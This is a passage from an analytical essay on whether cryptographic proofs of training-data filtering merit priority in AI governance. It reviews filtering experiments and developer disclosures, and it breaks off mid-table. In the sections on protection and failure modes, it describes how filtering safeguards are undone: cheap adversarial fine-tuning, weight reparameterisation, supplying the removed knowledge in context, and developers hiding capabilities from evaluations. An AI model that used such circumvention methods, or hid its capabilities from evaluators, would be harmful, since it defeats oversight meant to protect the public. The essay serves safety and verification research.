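# Whether cryptographic proofs of data filtering merit priority in AI governance research

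## What would a proof of data filtering show?

Data filtering means removing documents on a hazardous subject from a language model's data before training. A common target is text that could help someone make a biological weapon, in the hope that a model trained without it will be less useful to such a person. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that claims about training data rest on trust and reputation, so outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word that the filtering happened. Developers have reason not to disclose the data, since they treat it as a trade secret and the removed documents would be dangerous to release as a collection.

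A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to show that it filtered its data and trained only on what was left. People who work on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that oversee AI development, have to decide whether to put money and talent into building such proofs ahead of other ways of checking a developer.

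### One claim, five links

Suppose a developer announces that it removed dual-use virology from a model's training data. Dual-use virology is research that could help both vaccine makers and weapon makers, such as work on which mutations help a virus spread. The developer is the prover, and the verifier might be a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government. Five things must hold for the announcement to be true in the sense the verifier cares about, and the developer could lie about any one of them while telling the truth about the rest.

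1. The developer committed to the raw corpus, so that it cannot later show the verifier a harmless collection assembled for the occasion.
2. The stated filter classifier (the program or small model that decides which documents go) ran on every document. Otherwise some batches could go round it.
3. The developer dropped the documents that the classifier flagged. What remains is the retained corpus.
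4. Training used the retained corpus and nothing else. Otherwise the dropped documents could come back through a second data stream.
5. The released weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, are the ones that this training produced. Otherwise the verifier could approve one model while customers use another.

In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) similarly describe AI development as a series of processes in which each proof takes the previous process's output as its input. They knew of no system that covered the whole series. They also single out the step from raw data to training data, where filtering happens, as one where current pipelines fall short.

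### Fixing a corpus without showing it

The first link uses a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the data in advance. The commitment should be binding, so that the developer cannot later substitute different data, and hiding, so that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the data.

The usual ingredient is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, say 256 bits. Changing one comma in the text gives an unrelated string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Now take a corpus of four documents: d1 is a recipe, d2 a football report, d3 a paper on making a virus more transmissible and d4 a tenancy agreement. The developer builds a hash tree over them:

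- It hashes each document, which gives h1 = H(d1), h2 = H(d2), h3 = H(d3) and h4 = H(d4).
- It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4).
- It hashes those two results together, root = H(h12, h34), and publishes the root.

The root is the commitment. If the verifier later asks whether the virus paper was in the raw corpus, the developer hands over d3, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes d3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, the paper was in the corpus when the developer published the root, because faking a match would require finding two inputs with the same hash. The verifier sees only one document and two hashes here, and would need about thirty hashes for a corpus of a billion documents, since each level of the tree halves the number of branches.

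A plain hash makes it hard to substitute a different document later, but it doesn't reliably hide which document was hashed. Anyone with a copy of the virus paper can hash it and recognise h3 if it appears. The standard remedy is to add a secret random number to each document before hashing.

Proving that data is absent from a training set is harder than proving that it is present. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, describes a method in which a bank commits to its customer records and every sample in another firm's training set is checked against them, without revealing the raw records to the auditor. This works for a known list of records, but the developer's claim covers a whole subject, virology, and a paraphrase of d3 has a different hash from d3. A proof that certain listed papers are missing would therefore be weak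 support for the claim. The proof has to involve a classifier that responds to content.

Suppose the classifier gives the four documents hazard scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.97 and 0.03, and the developer drops anything above 0.5. The developer then builds a second tree over d1, d2 and d4 and publishes a second root. The proof must show, roughly, that the documents under the second root are exactly those under the first root that this classifier scores at 0.5 or below. The verifier has the two roots and a description of the classifier (or a commitment to it) but never sees a document. Balan and colleagues suggest that the developer could build such a proof by aggregating many small proofs, one for each run of the filtering model.

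A verifier who cares only about the finished model arguably needs only a proof that every document in the retained corpus scores 0.5 or below. The raw corpus matters if the verifier also wants to know that the developer removed flagged documents whole and didn't reword them until they passed. Even then, the commitment can reveal only rewording done after the developer publishes the first root.

### What a valid proof guarantees

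Three properties define a zero-knowledge proof.

*Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. A developer that dropped d3 can produce a proof that passes.

*Soundness* means that no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false statement, except with negligible probability. A developer that kept d3 therefore can't produce a passing proof. In many practical systems, soundness holds only against a cheating prover with limited computing power. Cryptographers call these systems "arguments", though most people call both kinds "proofs".

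*Zero knowledge* means that the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true. The statement itself is public, and it can reveal more than a developer would like. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) lists as a limitation that its protocol hides a model's weights but reveals its architecture. Balan and colleagues add that a proof of training exposes the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too. For filtering, publishing the classifier would let anyone look for hazardous text that slips past it, but keeping it secret would prevent the verifier from judging whether it is any good. A developer could perhaps commit to the classifier and let a trusted expert test it in private, but this would bring back some of the trust that cryptography was supposed to replace.

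### A proof covers only the links it encodes

Soundness covers only the exact statement that the prover encoded, and it is easy to read more into a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems by what they certify: that a committed model produced a given output, that each training step ran correctly on committed data, or that training had a particular property. A full proof of filtering would need at least the first kind of proof for the classifier's runs and the second kind for the training.

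The second kind is called proof of training. It shows that committed weights came from running a stated procedure on committed data, but a verifier learns nothing from it about what those data contain. For example, *ZKBoost* (2026), which concerns a family of decision-tree models, defines soundness to mean that the prover must know some dataset from which the training algorithm yields the model. A dataset made up entirely of virology papers would meet that condition.

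Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, assume that the committed dataset is authentic, exclude a provider who forges it from their threat model, and note that earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption. *ZKPROV* (2025) argues that even a correct proof of training does not tie the model to an authorised dataset. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues check the data's content in a separate step. The developer first proves that its weights came from training on the committed data. An auditor can then name any function of those data, such as a check for copyrighted text, and the developer returns the result with a second proof. To check filtering, the auditor would name the filtering classifier as the function.

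Suppose a developer proved all five links. The remaining doubts are of different kinds, and more cryptography would help with only some of them.

A proof of data filtering would not show whether the classifier is right. It can show that a given program scored document d3 at 0.97, because that is a computation, but whether d3 is hazardous is a matter of expert judgement. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study computations that consult an outside source, such as a human judge or a laboratory experiment. They show that, in a standard idealised model of hash functions, no zero-knowledge proof system can handle all such computations, even if the prover and verifier may run for much longer than the computation itself. This limit does not apply if the outside source cryptographically signs each answer. So if a panel of virologists signed its labels, a developer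 could prove that it dropped everything the panel marked as hazardous, though the verifier would still have to trust the panel.

It is also hard to prove that a model was trained *only* on the retained corpus. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes the simplest way to cheat: train first on a private dataset, then on the approved one, and report only the second. A proof rules this out if it starts from fresh random weights and covers every training step, because each set of weights has to follow from the one before. A proof that starts from an already trained model does not rule it out.

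Choi and colleagues, who check training with methods that need less computation than a full proof but give less certainty, propose a partial remedy. They derive both the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one bit of one document then gives a completely different order, so a developer can't train first and invent a matching dataset afterwards. The verifier also retrains selected stretches of the run to see whether extra data went in. The researchers concede that this check would miss a modest amount of data added within a few stretches. If the literature on a subject is fairly small, a worrying share of it could probably go undetected.

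The separate proofs must also be tied to the same data. Sharma's protocol uses one commitment to the data for the proof of training and another for checking the records, and nothing in the mathematics yet forces both to refer to the same data. The thesis names this as its main open problem. The proof of training must also be tied to the model that people use. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can hash the file and compare it with the commitment. If customers reach the model only through the developer's servers, they need a further proof that their answers come from the committed weights. Without it, as Balan and colleagues observe, a proof of training confirms only that such a model exists. Any further training between the proof and the release would also need to be covered.

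### Process claims, outcome claims and the rival methods

A process claim describes how a developer made a model, such as "We removed dual-use virology from the training data." An outcome claim describes what the finished model can do, such as "This model cannot give useful help with enhancing a virus." Either can be true without the other. A model trained without the virology might work it out from general biology or read it in a document that a user supplies, and a model trained on it might never have learned it well. Cryptographic proofs can also go beyond process claims. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, which is closer to an outcome claim.

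Three other methods compete with proofs of filtering for the same researchers and budgets.

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about which code it ran. If the filtering and training code ran inside a protected area of such chips, the signatures would support the same claim about the process as a cryptographic proof, with much less computation. However, the verifier has to trust the chip and its maker, and Balan and colleagues note that attackers can compromise protected hardware.

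In an audit, the developer lets people inspect its data, code and records, and perhaps repeat parts of the filtering or training run to see whether the results match. This needs little new technology, but it does need someone whom both sides trust with the developer's secrets. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that such a party often doesn't exist.

Capability evaluations test the finished model's knowledge and abilities rather than the process that produced it. They bear directly on the outcome, which is usually what a regulator cares about. However, a model may fail a test only because the tester asked badly, and Choi and colleagues point out that a developer can hide a model's capabilities from these tests.

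### What "priority" means

Calling proofs of filtering a priority means more than saying they have value. It means that the next researcher or the next million dollars would do more good there than in attestation, audits or evaluations. A method can be the best in theory and still not merit priority, for example because it will arrive too late or because a cheaper method gives most of the same assurance.

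The value of governance funding also depends on who else would fund the work. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built their system on halo2, a proving system from the cryptocurrency project Zcash, so some of the underlying cryptography will probably improve even without AI governance funding. A proof that a hazard classifier ran on every document in a training corpus has fewer obvious commercial buyers, so governance money would plausibly make more difference there than in proof systems generally.

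## How much protection does filtering give when it is done as claimed?

A proof of filtering can be no more useful than the filtering itself. If the developer is honest and all five links hold, from the raw corpus to the released weights, how much harder does filtering make it to misuse the model?

Open-weight models are the hardest to protect because anyone can download and modify them. In adversarial fine-tuning, someone trains such a model further on hazardous text to give it a missing capability. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if undoing it takes a lot of this training. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually remove most safeguards, because developers add them after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its knowledge.

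### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same architecture and amount of training but different filtering, so differences between them can fairly be attributed to the filter.

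The full filter had two stages. The first used a blocklist of terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. It flagged any document containing two or more of these terms, and about 91.6% of pretraining documents passed without going to the second stage. There, a small text classifier called ModernBERT processed the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless also passed. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training.

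The strong filter used only the blocklist, without the classifier. It removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase of training. The weak filter used the same blocklist for pretraining but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96% of documents. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of what the blocklist had caught in that phase, which suggests that the strong filter removed a good deal of harmless science. Because the strong filter used no classifier, a developer could reproduce it with word lookups alone, which are much simpler to prove than a neural network's computation.

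The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. They didn't test whether the models could help make a weapon. A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and built a second version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second version, and they had no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

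Without tampering, filtering did not clearly beat the alternatives. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material, did slightly better on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. But under fine-tuning, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions did not change.

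### What an attacker would have to pay for

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run a few thousand more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run takes about ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip and costs roughly $50.

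That estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining one could be the real bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which would take scarcer expertise to collect. On this view, filtering protects mainly by making an attacker reassemble the removed knowledge, and the cost of computing hardly matters. This seems right, but nobody has established how much effort an attacker must put into a dataset before fine-tuning on it works. The removed documents also came largely from public web text, so someone who knows what to look for could still find much of the raw material.

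Any figure for tamper resistance also depends on which attacks the researchers thought to try. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the Deep Ignorance models. They found that re-expressing the weights in an equivalent form, which doesn't change the model's outputs, nearly erased the filtered model's advantage. They conclude that safety measures in pretraining may give little or no tamper resistance, which is probably too strong given the evidence so far. Their attack was short, and they repeated it only three times. On questions held out from the fine-tuning, the filtered model still averaged 54%, against 60% for the unfiltered one, though the error ranges overlap.

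A mathematical result shows that the absence of information from a model cannot by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it. Even with a flawless proof of filtering, a regulator would therefore not know how long the safeguard would withstand an attack.

A user can also get round filtering without fine-tuning, by giving the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning and retrieval combined.

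They reply that a person who can find the hazardous document could read it without the model. This is reasonable for the fairly weak models they trained, but less convincing for a model that can explain a difficult paper to a novice, who arguably needs the explanation as well as the document.

### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Frontier models are far larger than 6.9 billion parameters, so it matters whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These models are too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them.

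The study's main measure is compute slowdown, which is how many times less training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and over 7,000 times with token filtering. Both figures rose with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and token filtering reduced performance in biology only slightly.

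In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the series to 5 billion parameters and tested subjects closer to the real concern, namely virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, along with a rarely used programming language. Again, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size on the removed subjects and stayed small elsewhere. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while large models also learn the specifics of a subject, which they can't learn once text about it is removed. They ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed tasks.

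These slowdowns measure what a model lacks at release. The results are less encouraging on how much work it takes to put the knowledge back. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU, a standard method for making a trained model forget. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical test and found that resistance to fine-tuning did not grow with model size under document filtering. They also tried active suppression, taking one step every 50 pretraining steps to make the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million fine-tuning tokens each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

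| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, fine-tuning undid document filtering with about one token for every 200,000 used in pretraining. Filtering in Deep Ignorance withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but the tests differed. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical papers well enough, and a model could learn the vocabulary and style of journal articles long before it learns the facts needed to answer exam questions. They also chose the most effective fine-tuning settings for each model, whereas Deep Ignorance reports a single learning rate. The models also differed in size and length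 of training. The durability of filtering seems to vary by orders of magnitude depending on what counts as recovery, so no single figure should be relied on heavily.

If suppression holds up at larger scale, a proof that the developer removed the documents would not cover the step that provided most of the protection. The developer would have to prove the whole training procedure, including the deliberate use of some removed documents.

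Nobody has shown that any of these trends hold for frontier models. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trends might reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous subject from the few samples that slip through the filter, or from a handful of examples found with a search tool. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the filter classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering noticeably less effective, although a stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier while somewhat weakening other abilities. Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, so the filter missed the hazardous documents in that half. The filtered models then predicted the removed subjects as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats getting good labels at scale as the critical difficulty of filtering.

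### Biological models

Developers usually release the weights of models trained on genetic or protein sequences. Filtering has been the preferred safeguard for these models, according to Maiwald and colleagues. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. This made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its other abilities. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on excluded genomes. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

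Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison by training models with and without viral proteins in the data. The models used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, and ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

Filtering worked, and worked better on larger models. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models gained only 36% as much accuracy as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. But a single family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences, so an average score can make a filter look more comprehensive than it is.

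The protection did not last, because fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive recovery, at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The computation needed rose with model size, from at most 4.6 exaFLOPs at 650 million parameters to between 14 and 24 at 3 billion (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). For much larger models, the computation could perhaps become a real obstacle.

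Differences in the data probably explain most of the contrast with Deep Ignorance. Most of the protein sequences are in public databases, already sorted by virus, so an attacker can collect them easily. If so, filtering is a durable safeguard only where the removed material is hard to collect, and a proof of filtering for a protein model of this size would certify a safeguard that an attacker could undo for less than $80. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Controlling the data might make filtering useful again, because their models relied on data from a virus family to predict it well.

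The researchers trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, which may understate the effect of filtering. The study may also overstate the protection, because they tried only ordinary fine-tuning and attacks that need fewer resources may exist. They measured skill with viral proteins but did not try to estimate the resulting risk of harm.

### Open weights and models behind an interface

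A company that serves a model through its own website or programming interface keeps the weights, so it can screen questions and answers for hazardous content, watch for suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses it discovers. It can do none of this for a downloaded copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users of open-weight models can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters, and that these models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months.

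The remaining protection for an open-weight model is whatever the developer built into the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, which favours keeping it out from the start. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates filtering among the most durable defences for open weights, but recommends combining it with others because of the retrieval problem. Filtering therefore has few serious alternatives for open-weight models, even if its advantage over them is smaller than the first results suggested.

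Filtering still adds some protection to a closed model, where it is one layer among several. Rathi and Radford point out that easy jailbreaks, meaning prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, get past the screening classifiers of closed models too. They add that a filtered model would have to reason at length about a subject it was not trained on, which gives those classifiers more to detect. If someone stole the weights, the model would keep the effects of filtering even without the company's screening.

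But the developer of a closed model also has more to lose by filtering, because its customers include vaccine researchers who could use the removed knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered version to the public and a full version to trusted users. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that it retrieves, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving it access to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for someone trusted. Roland and colleagues store each sensitive subject in a separate module that the developer can switch off, which comes close to the effect of filtering and avoids training a separate model for every group of users. A company that used their method would still train on the hazardous documents, so it could not prove that it had filtered them out.

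### Knowledge, skills and behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering suits hazards that depend on specific facts found in relatively few documents. This would explain why Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, who filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. A model can be rude, or try to comply with a harmful request, without any rare knowledge, and it may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. But it is unlikely to reconstruct the details of a technical protocol from unrelated text.

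Filtering out a subject can also affect how well a developer controls the model's behaviour on that subject. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and rarely refused ordinary ones. The model with medical documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

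Filtering is poorly suited to removing general skills such as planning an experiment, debugging a program or working through an unfamiliar paper. These skills draw on material spread across the whole corpus, and no classifier could remove that material without ruining the model. Even a well-defined subject overlaps with its neighbours. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, document filtering raised the error measure by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general questions. The filtering was meant to preserve knowledge of biology, but the increase there was about a third of the increase for medicine.

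Cybersecurity is probably the hardest of the commonly discussed cases to filter. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity research papers from the training data, which made their models worse at predicting such papers, but they kept most ordinary code. People who can read code closely can often find its flaws, and the same may well be true of models. A filter meant to stop a model from finding flaws would have to remove much of the programming material that makes it useful to legitimate users.

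## Is a false claim about filtering the main point of failure?

A proof of filtering mainly guards against a developer that falsely claims to have removed hazardous data. But filtering can also fail when the developer is honest, for example because its classifier misses documents or someone fine-tunes the model after release. If these failures cause most of the remaining danger, even a perfect proof would do little to reduce it.

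### Seven ways the safeguard can fail

The table applies to a sound proof that covers pretraining, from the raw corpus to the weights at the end of that phase. An extended proof would also cover every later stage of training up to release.

| Failure | Would a proof catch it? |
|---|---|
| The developer does not filter, and does not claim to | No, though a missing proof stands out if a customer or regulator expects one |
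| The developer removes the wrong subject matter | No |
| The classifier misses hazardous documents | No |
| Hazardous material enters in later training | Only an extended proof would |
| A pipeline error lets flagged documents through | Yes, unless the error is in the code or settings that the developer committed to |
| The developer lies about having filtered | Yes, for the stages the proof covers |
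| Someone restores the capability after release | No |

To filter the right material, a developer has to know which documents make a model dangerous. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by targeting an existing test, WMDP-Bio. They warn that in real use, any boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour tends to leave grey areas that people can exploit. A developer could prove that it removed every paper on virus transmissibility and still have trained the model on the laboratory advice that a novice needs more.

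An experiment at Anthropic shows that a classifier can score well in tests and still fail to filter real data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers had no labelled real documents, so they tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions on what to flag, had an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean that it found every hazardous document and raised no false alarms. But when the researchers combined it with a smaller classifier to filter real pretraining data, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about CBRN weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic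 ones.

The smaller classifier worked better alone. It reduced the model's accuracy on these questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Anthropic could have produced an equally valid proof for either filter. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about imperfect classifiers, and report that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if the developer uses enough compute in pretraining.

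Hazardous material can also arrive after the main filtering step. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, the company crawled the web for this model until about May 2026, but the latest training data date from 6 August, four weeks before release. OpenAI also used conversations with users of its products, work samples from experienced professionals, and synthetic data generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and more specialised models. If one of those models had learned hazardous biology, the text it generated could pass some of that knowledge on to Astra.

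Training after pretraining can also be complicated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the developer of the language model Beam trained two "teacher" models, one for general ability and one for safety, and then merged what they had learned into the final model. A proof limited to pretraining would cover none of these steps.

Even an extended proof would depend on a classifier recognising the later material as hazardous, which may be hard when the text is synthetic. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite documents on biological threats with false information, then added them to the final phase of training to try to mislead the model being trained. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that the models learned to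 exploit patterns in the questions, so the higher scores may not reflect real knowledge. Still, few people would have expected deliberately false text to raise the scores.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI made the most specific claim about hazard filtering by a leading developer when it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. It states in the model card that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of what gpt-oss could do after malicious fine-tuning, adds that the company roughly halved several biology datasets. Halving a dataset is much weaker than removing it, because a model can often learn a fact from the documents that remain.

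OpenAI's descriptions of its main closed models are vaguer. The *GPT-5* system card, also from August 2025, mentions classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive content, and gives sexual content involving minors as its example. The data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it names is reducing personal information. The EU summary for the same model describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety". It also lists keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files as possible ways of removing illegal content. Most published virology is legal, so a company could answer that part of the EU form fully without mentioning virology.

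Anthropic has published much more about how hazard filtering might work than about whether its products use it. Chen and colleagues do not state that any released Claude model was trained on data filtered in this way. Anthropic writes on its Transparency Hub that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could mean anything from removing spam to removing virology. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's relative weakness in cyber offence and biological threats partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. This may mean only that the company left out specialised exercises late in training, in which case a proof about a document filter would not capture the omission.

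Some developers describe their filtering in reasonable detail without mentioning weapons. Beam's developer removed duplicates, personal data and sexual material from the pretraining corpus, and left detection of "individual harms" to future work. The best-known open-weight developers disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found that training data was among the areas where companies disclose least. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points, while IBM scored 95. The index has three items on data processing but none specifically on hazardous subjects, so a low score doesn't show that a company leaves hazardous documents in, only that outsiders have little information about its practices.

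*GPAI Training Transparency*, by the Dublin research group AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), examines the summaries of training content that the EU requires. AIAL found 80 summaries but could not find one for 46 models that it thinks need one, including gpt-oss. It gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. One summary from Pleias, a small developer, got an A+ for both, so a detailed summary is possible.

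Maiwald and colleagues say that filtering dual-use information is widespread in production models. That may be right, but it relies on developers' own reports. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed statements that frontier developers made in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developer filtered, how, how much, or how it judged the result.

This vagueness lets a company take credit for filtering without doing much of it or lying about it. The company can write that it filtered its data "for safety", which is probably true of almost every large model, and it needs to lie only if someone demands a specific claim.

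### Errors and lies on record

None of these disclosures, and none of the filtering research described so far, documents a developer lying about removing hazardous data. This is weak evidence that developers are honest, because outsiders have almost no way to catch a lie. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind Deep Ignorance, said that the large AI companies could certainly filter their data, "and who knows if they do it".

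The absence of scandals is only weak evidence that false claims about filtering are rare, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 20 developers claim to filter, that 10% of these claims are false, and that each false claim has a 2% chance of being exposed, perhaps through a leak or a lawsuit. The chance that none is exposed is then 0.998^20, or about 96%. If half of the claims were false, it would still be about 82%.

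Testing the model doesn't show whether a filtering claim is false either, since a poor filter can produce the same result as a false claim. Anthropic's filtered model still had much of the knowledge being tested, and an outsider who tested only that model could not have told whether the company had filtered at all. Image generators offer a similar example. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares three generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, and finds that users produced much less sexual content with the generation whose developer had filtered such content from its training data. Filtering appears not to have been a strong safeguard for another model, judging by its popularity for making sexual content. The classifier may have missed too much, users may have fine-tuned the ability back in, or the developer may have filtered less than it claimed. A proof would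 rule out the last explanation but wouldn't distinguish between the other two.

Evidence on honest errors is not much better. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel that found harmful and abusive material in training datasets. These findings show that unwanted content reaches large corpora, but they don't show that a filter failed to run, which is the kind of error a proof would catch. Test questions might be a better measure, since developers have good reason to keep them out of training data and a leak inflates the model's scores. But Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with its tests.

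AI companies make mistakes even in work that is more visible to outsiders. Nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected its published results on a health test because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A similar mistake in a data pipeline, such as a batch of documents skipping the classifier, would be less likely to surface because nobody outside the company sees the data.

Filtering is so cheap that lying to avoid it would be foolish, which suggests that outright lies are fairly rare. In Deep Ignorance, filtering the data for a model trained on 550 billion tokens took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. If computing time rises in proportion to the data, filtering ten trillion tokens, the minimum for GPT-6 Astra's text according to OpenAI's summary, would take about 52,000 chip-hours. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that is roughly $200,000,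 a tiny part of the cost of a frontier model.

The larger drawback of filtering is that it makes a model less useful to biologists. A developer worried about this can choose a narrow target or a lenient threshold and still truthfully say that it filtered its data. Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, each giving a different balance between safety and usefulness. Developers are probably more tempted to filter lightly than to lie, and a proof doesn't address light filtering unless the verifier also judges the filter.

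### Dividing up the risk

Suppose the harm that people could do with hazardous knowledge from AI models, after all of today's filtering, amounts to 100 units. The table divides these units among the seven failures, and each share is the amount that would disappear if that failure alone stopped happening. The numbers are guesses. The largest shares go to developers that do not filter, because so few developers describe hazard filtering, and to capability regained after release, because fine-tuning or retrieval can often get round filtering.

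| Failure | Share of risk | Removed by a pretraining proof | Removed by an extended proof |
|---|---|---|---|
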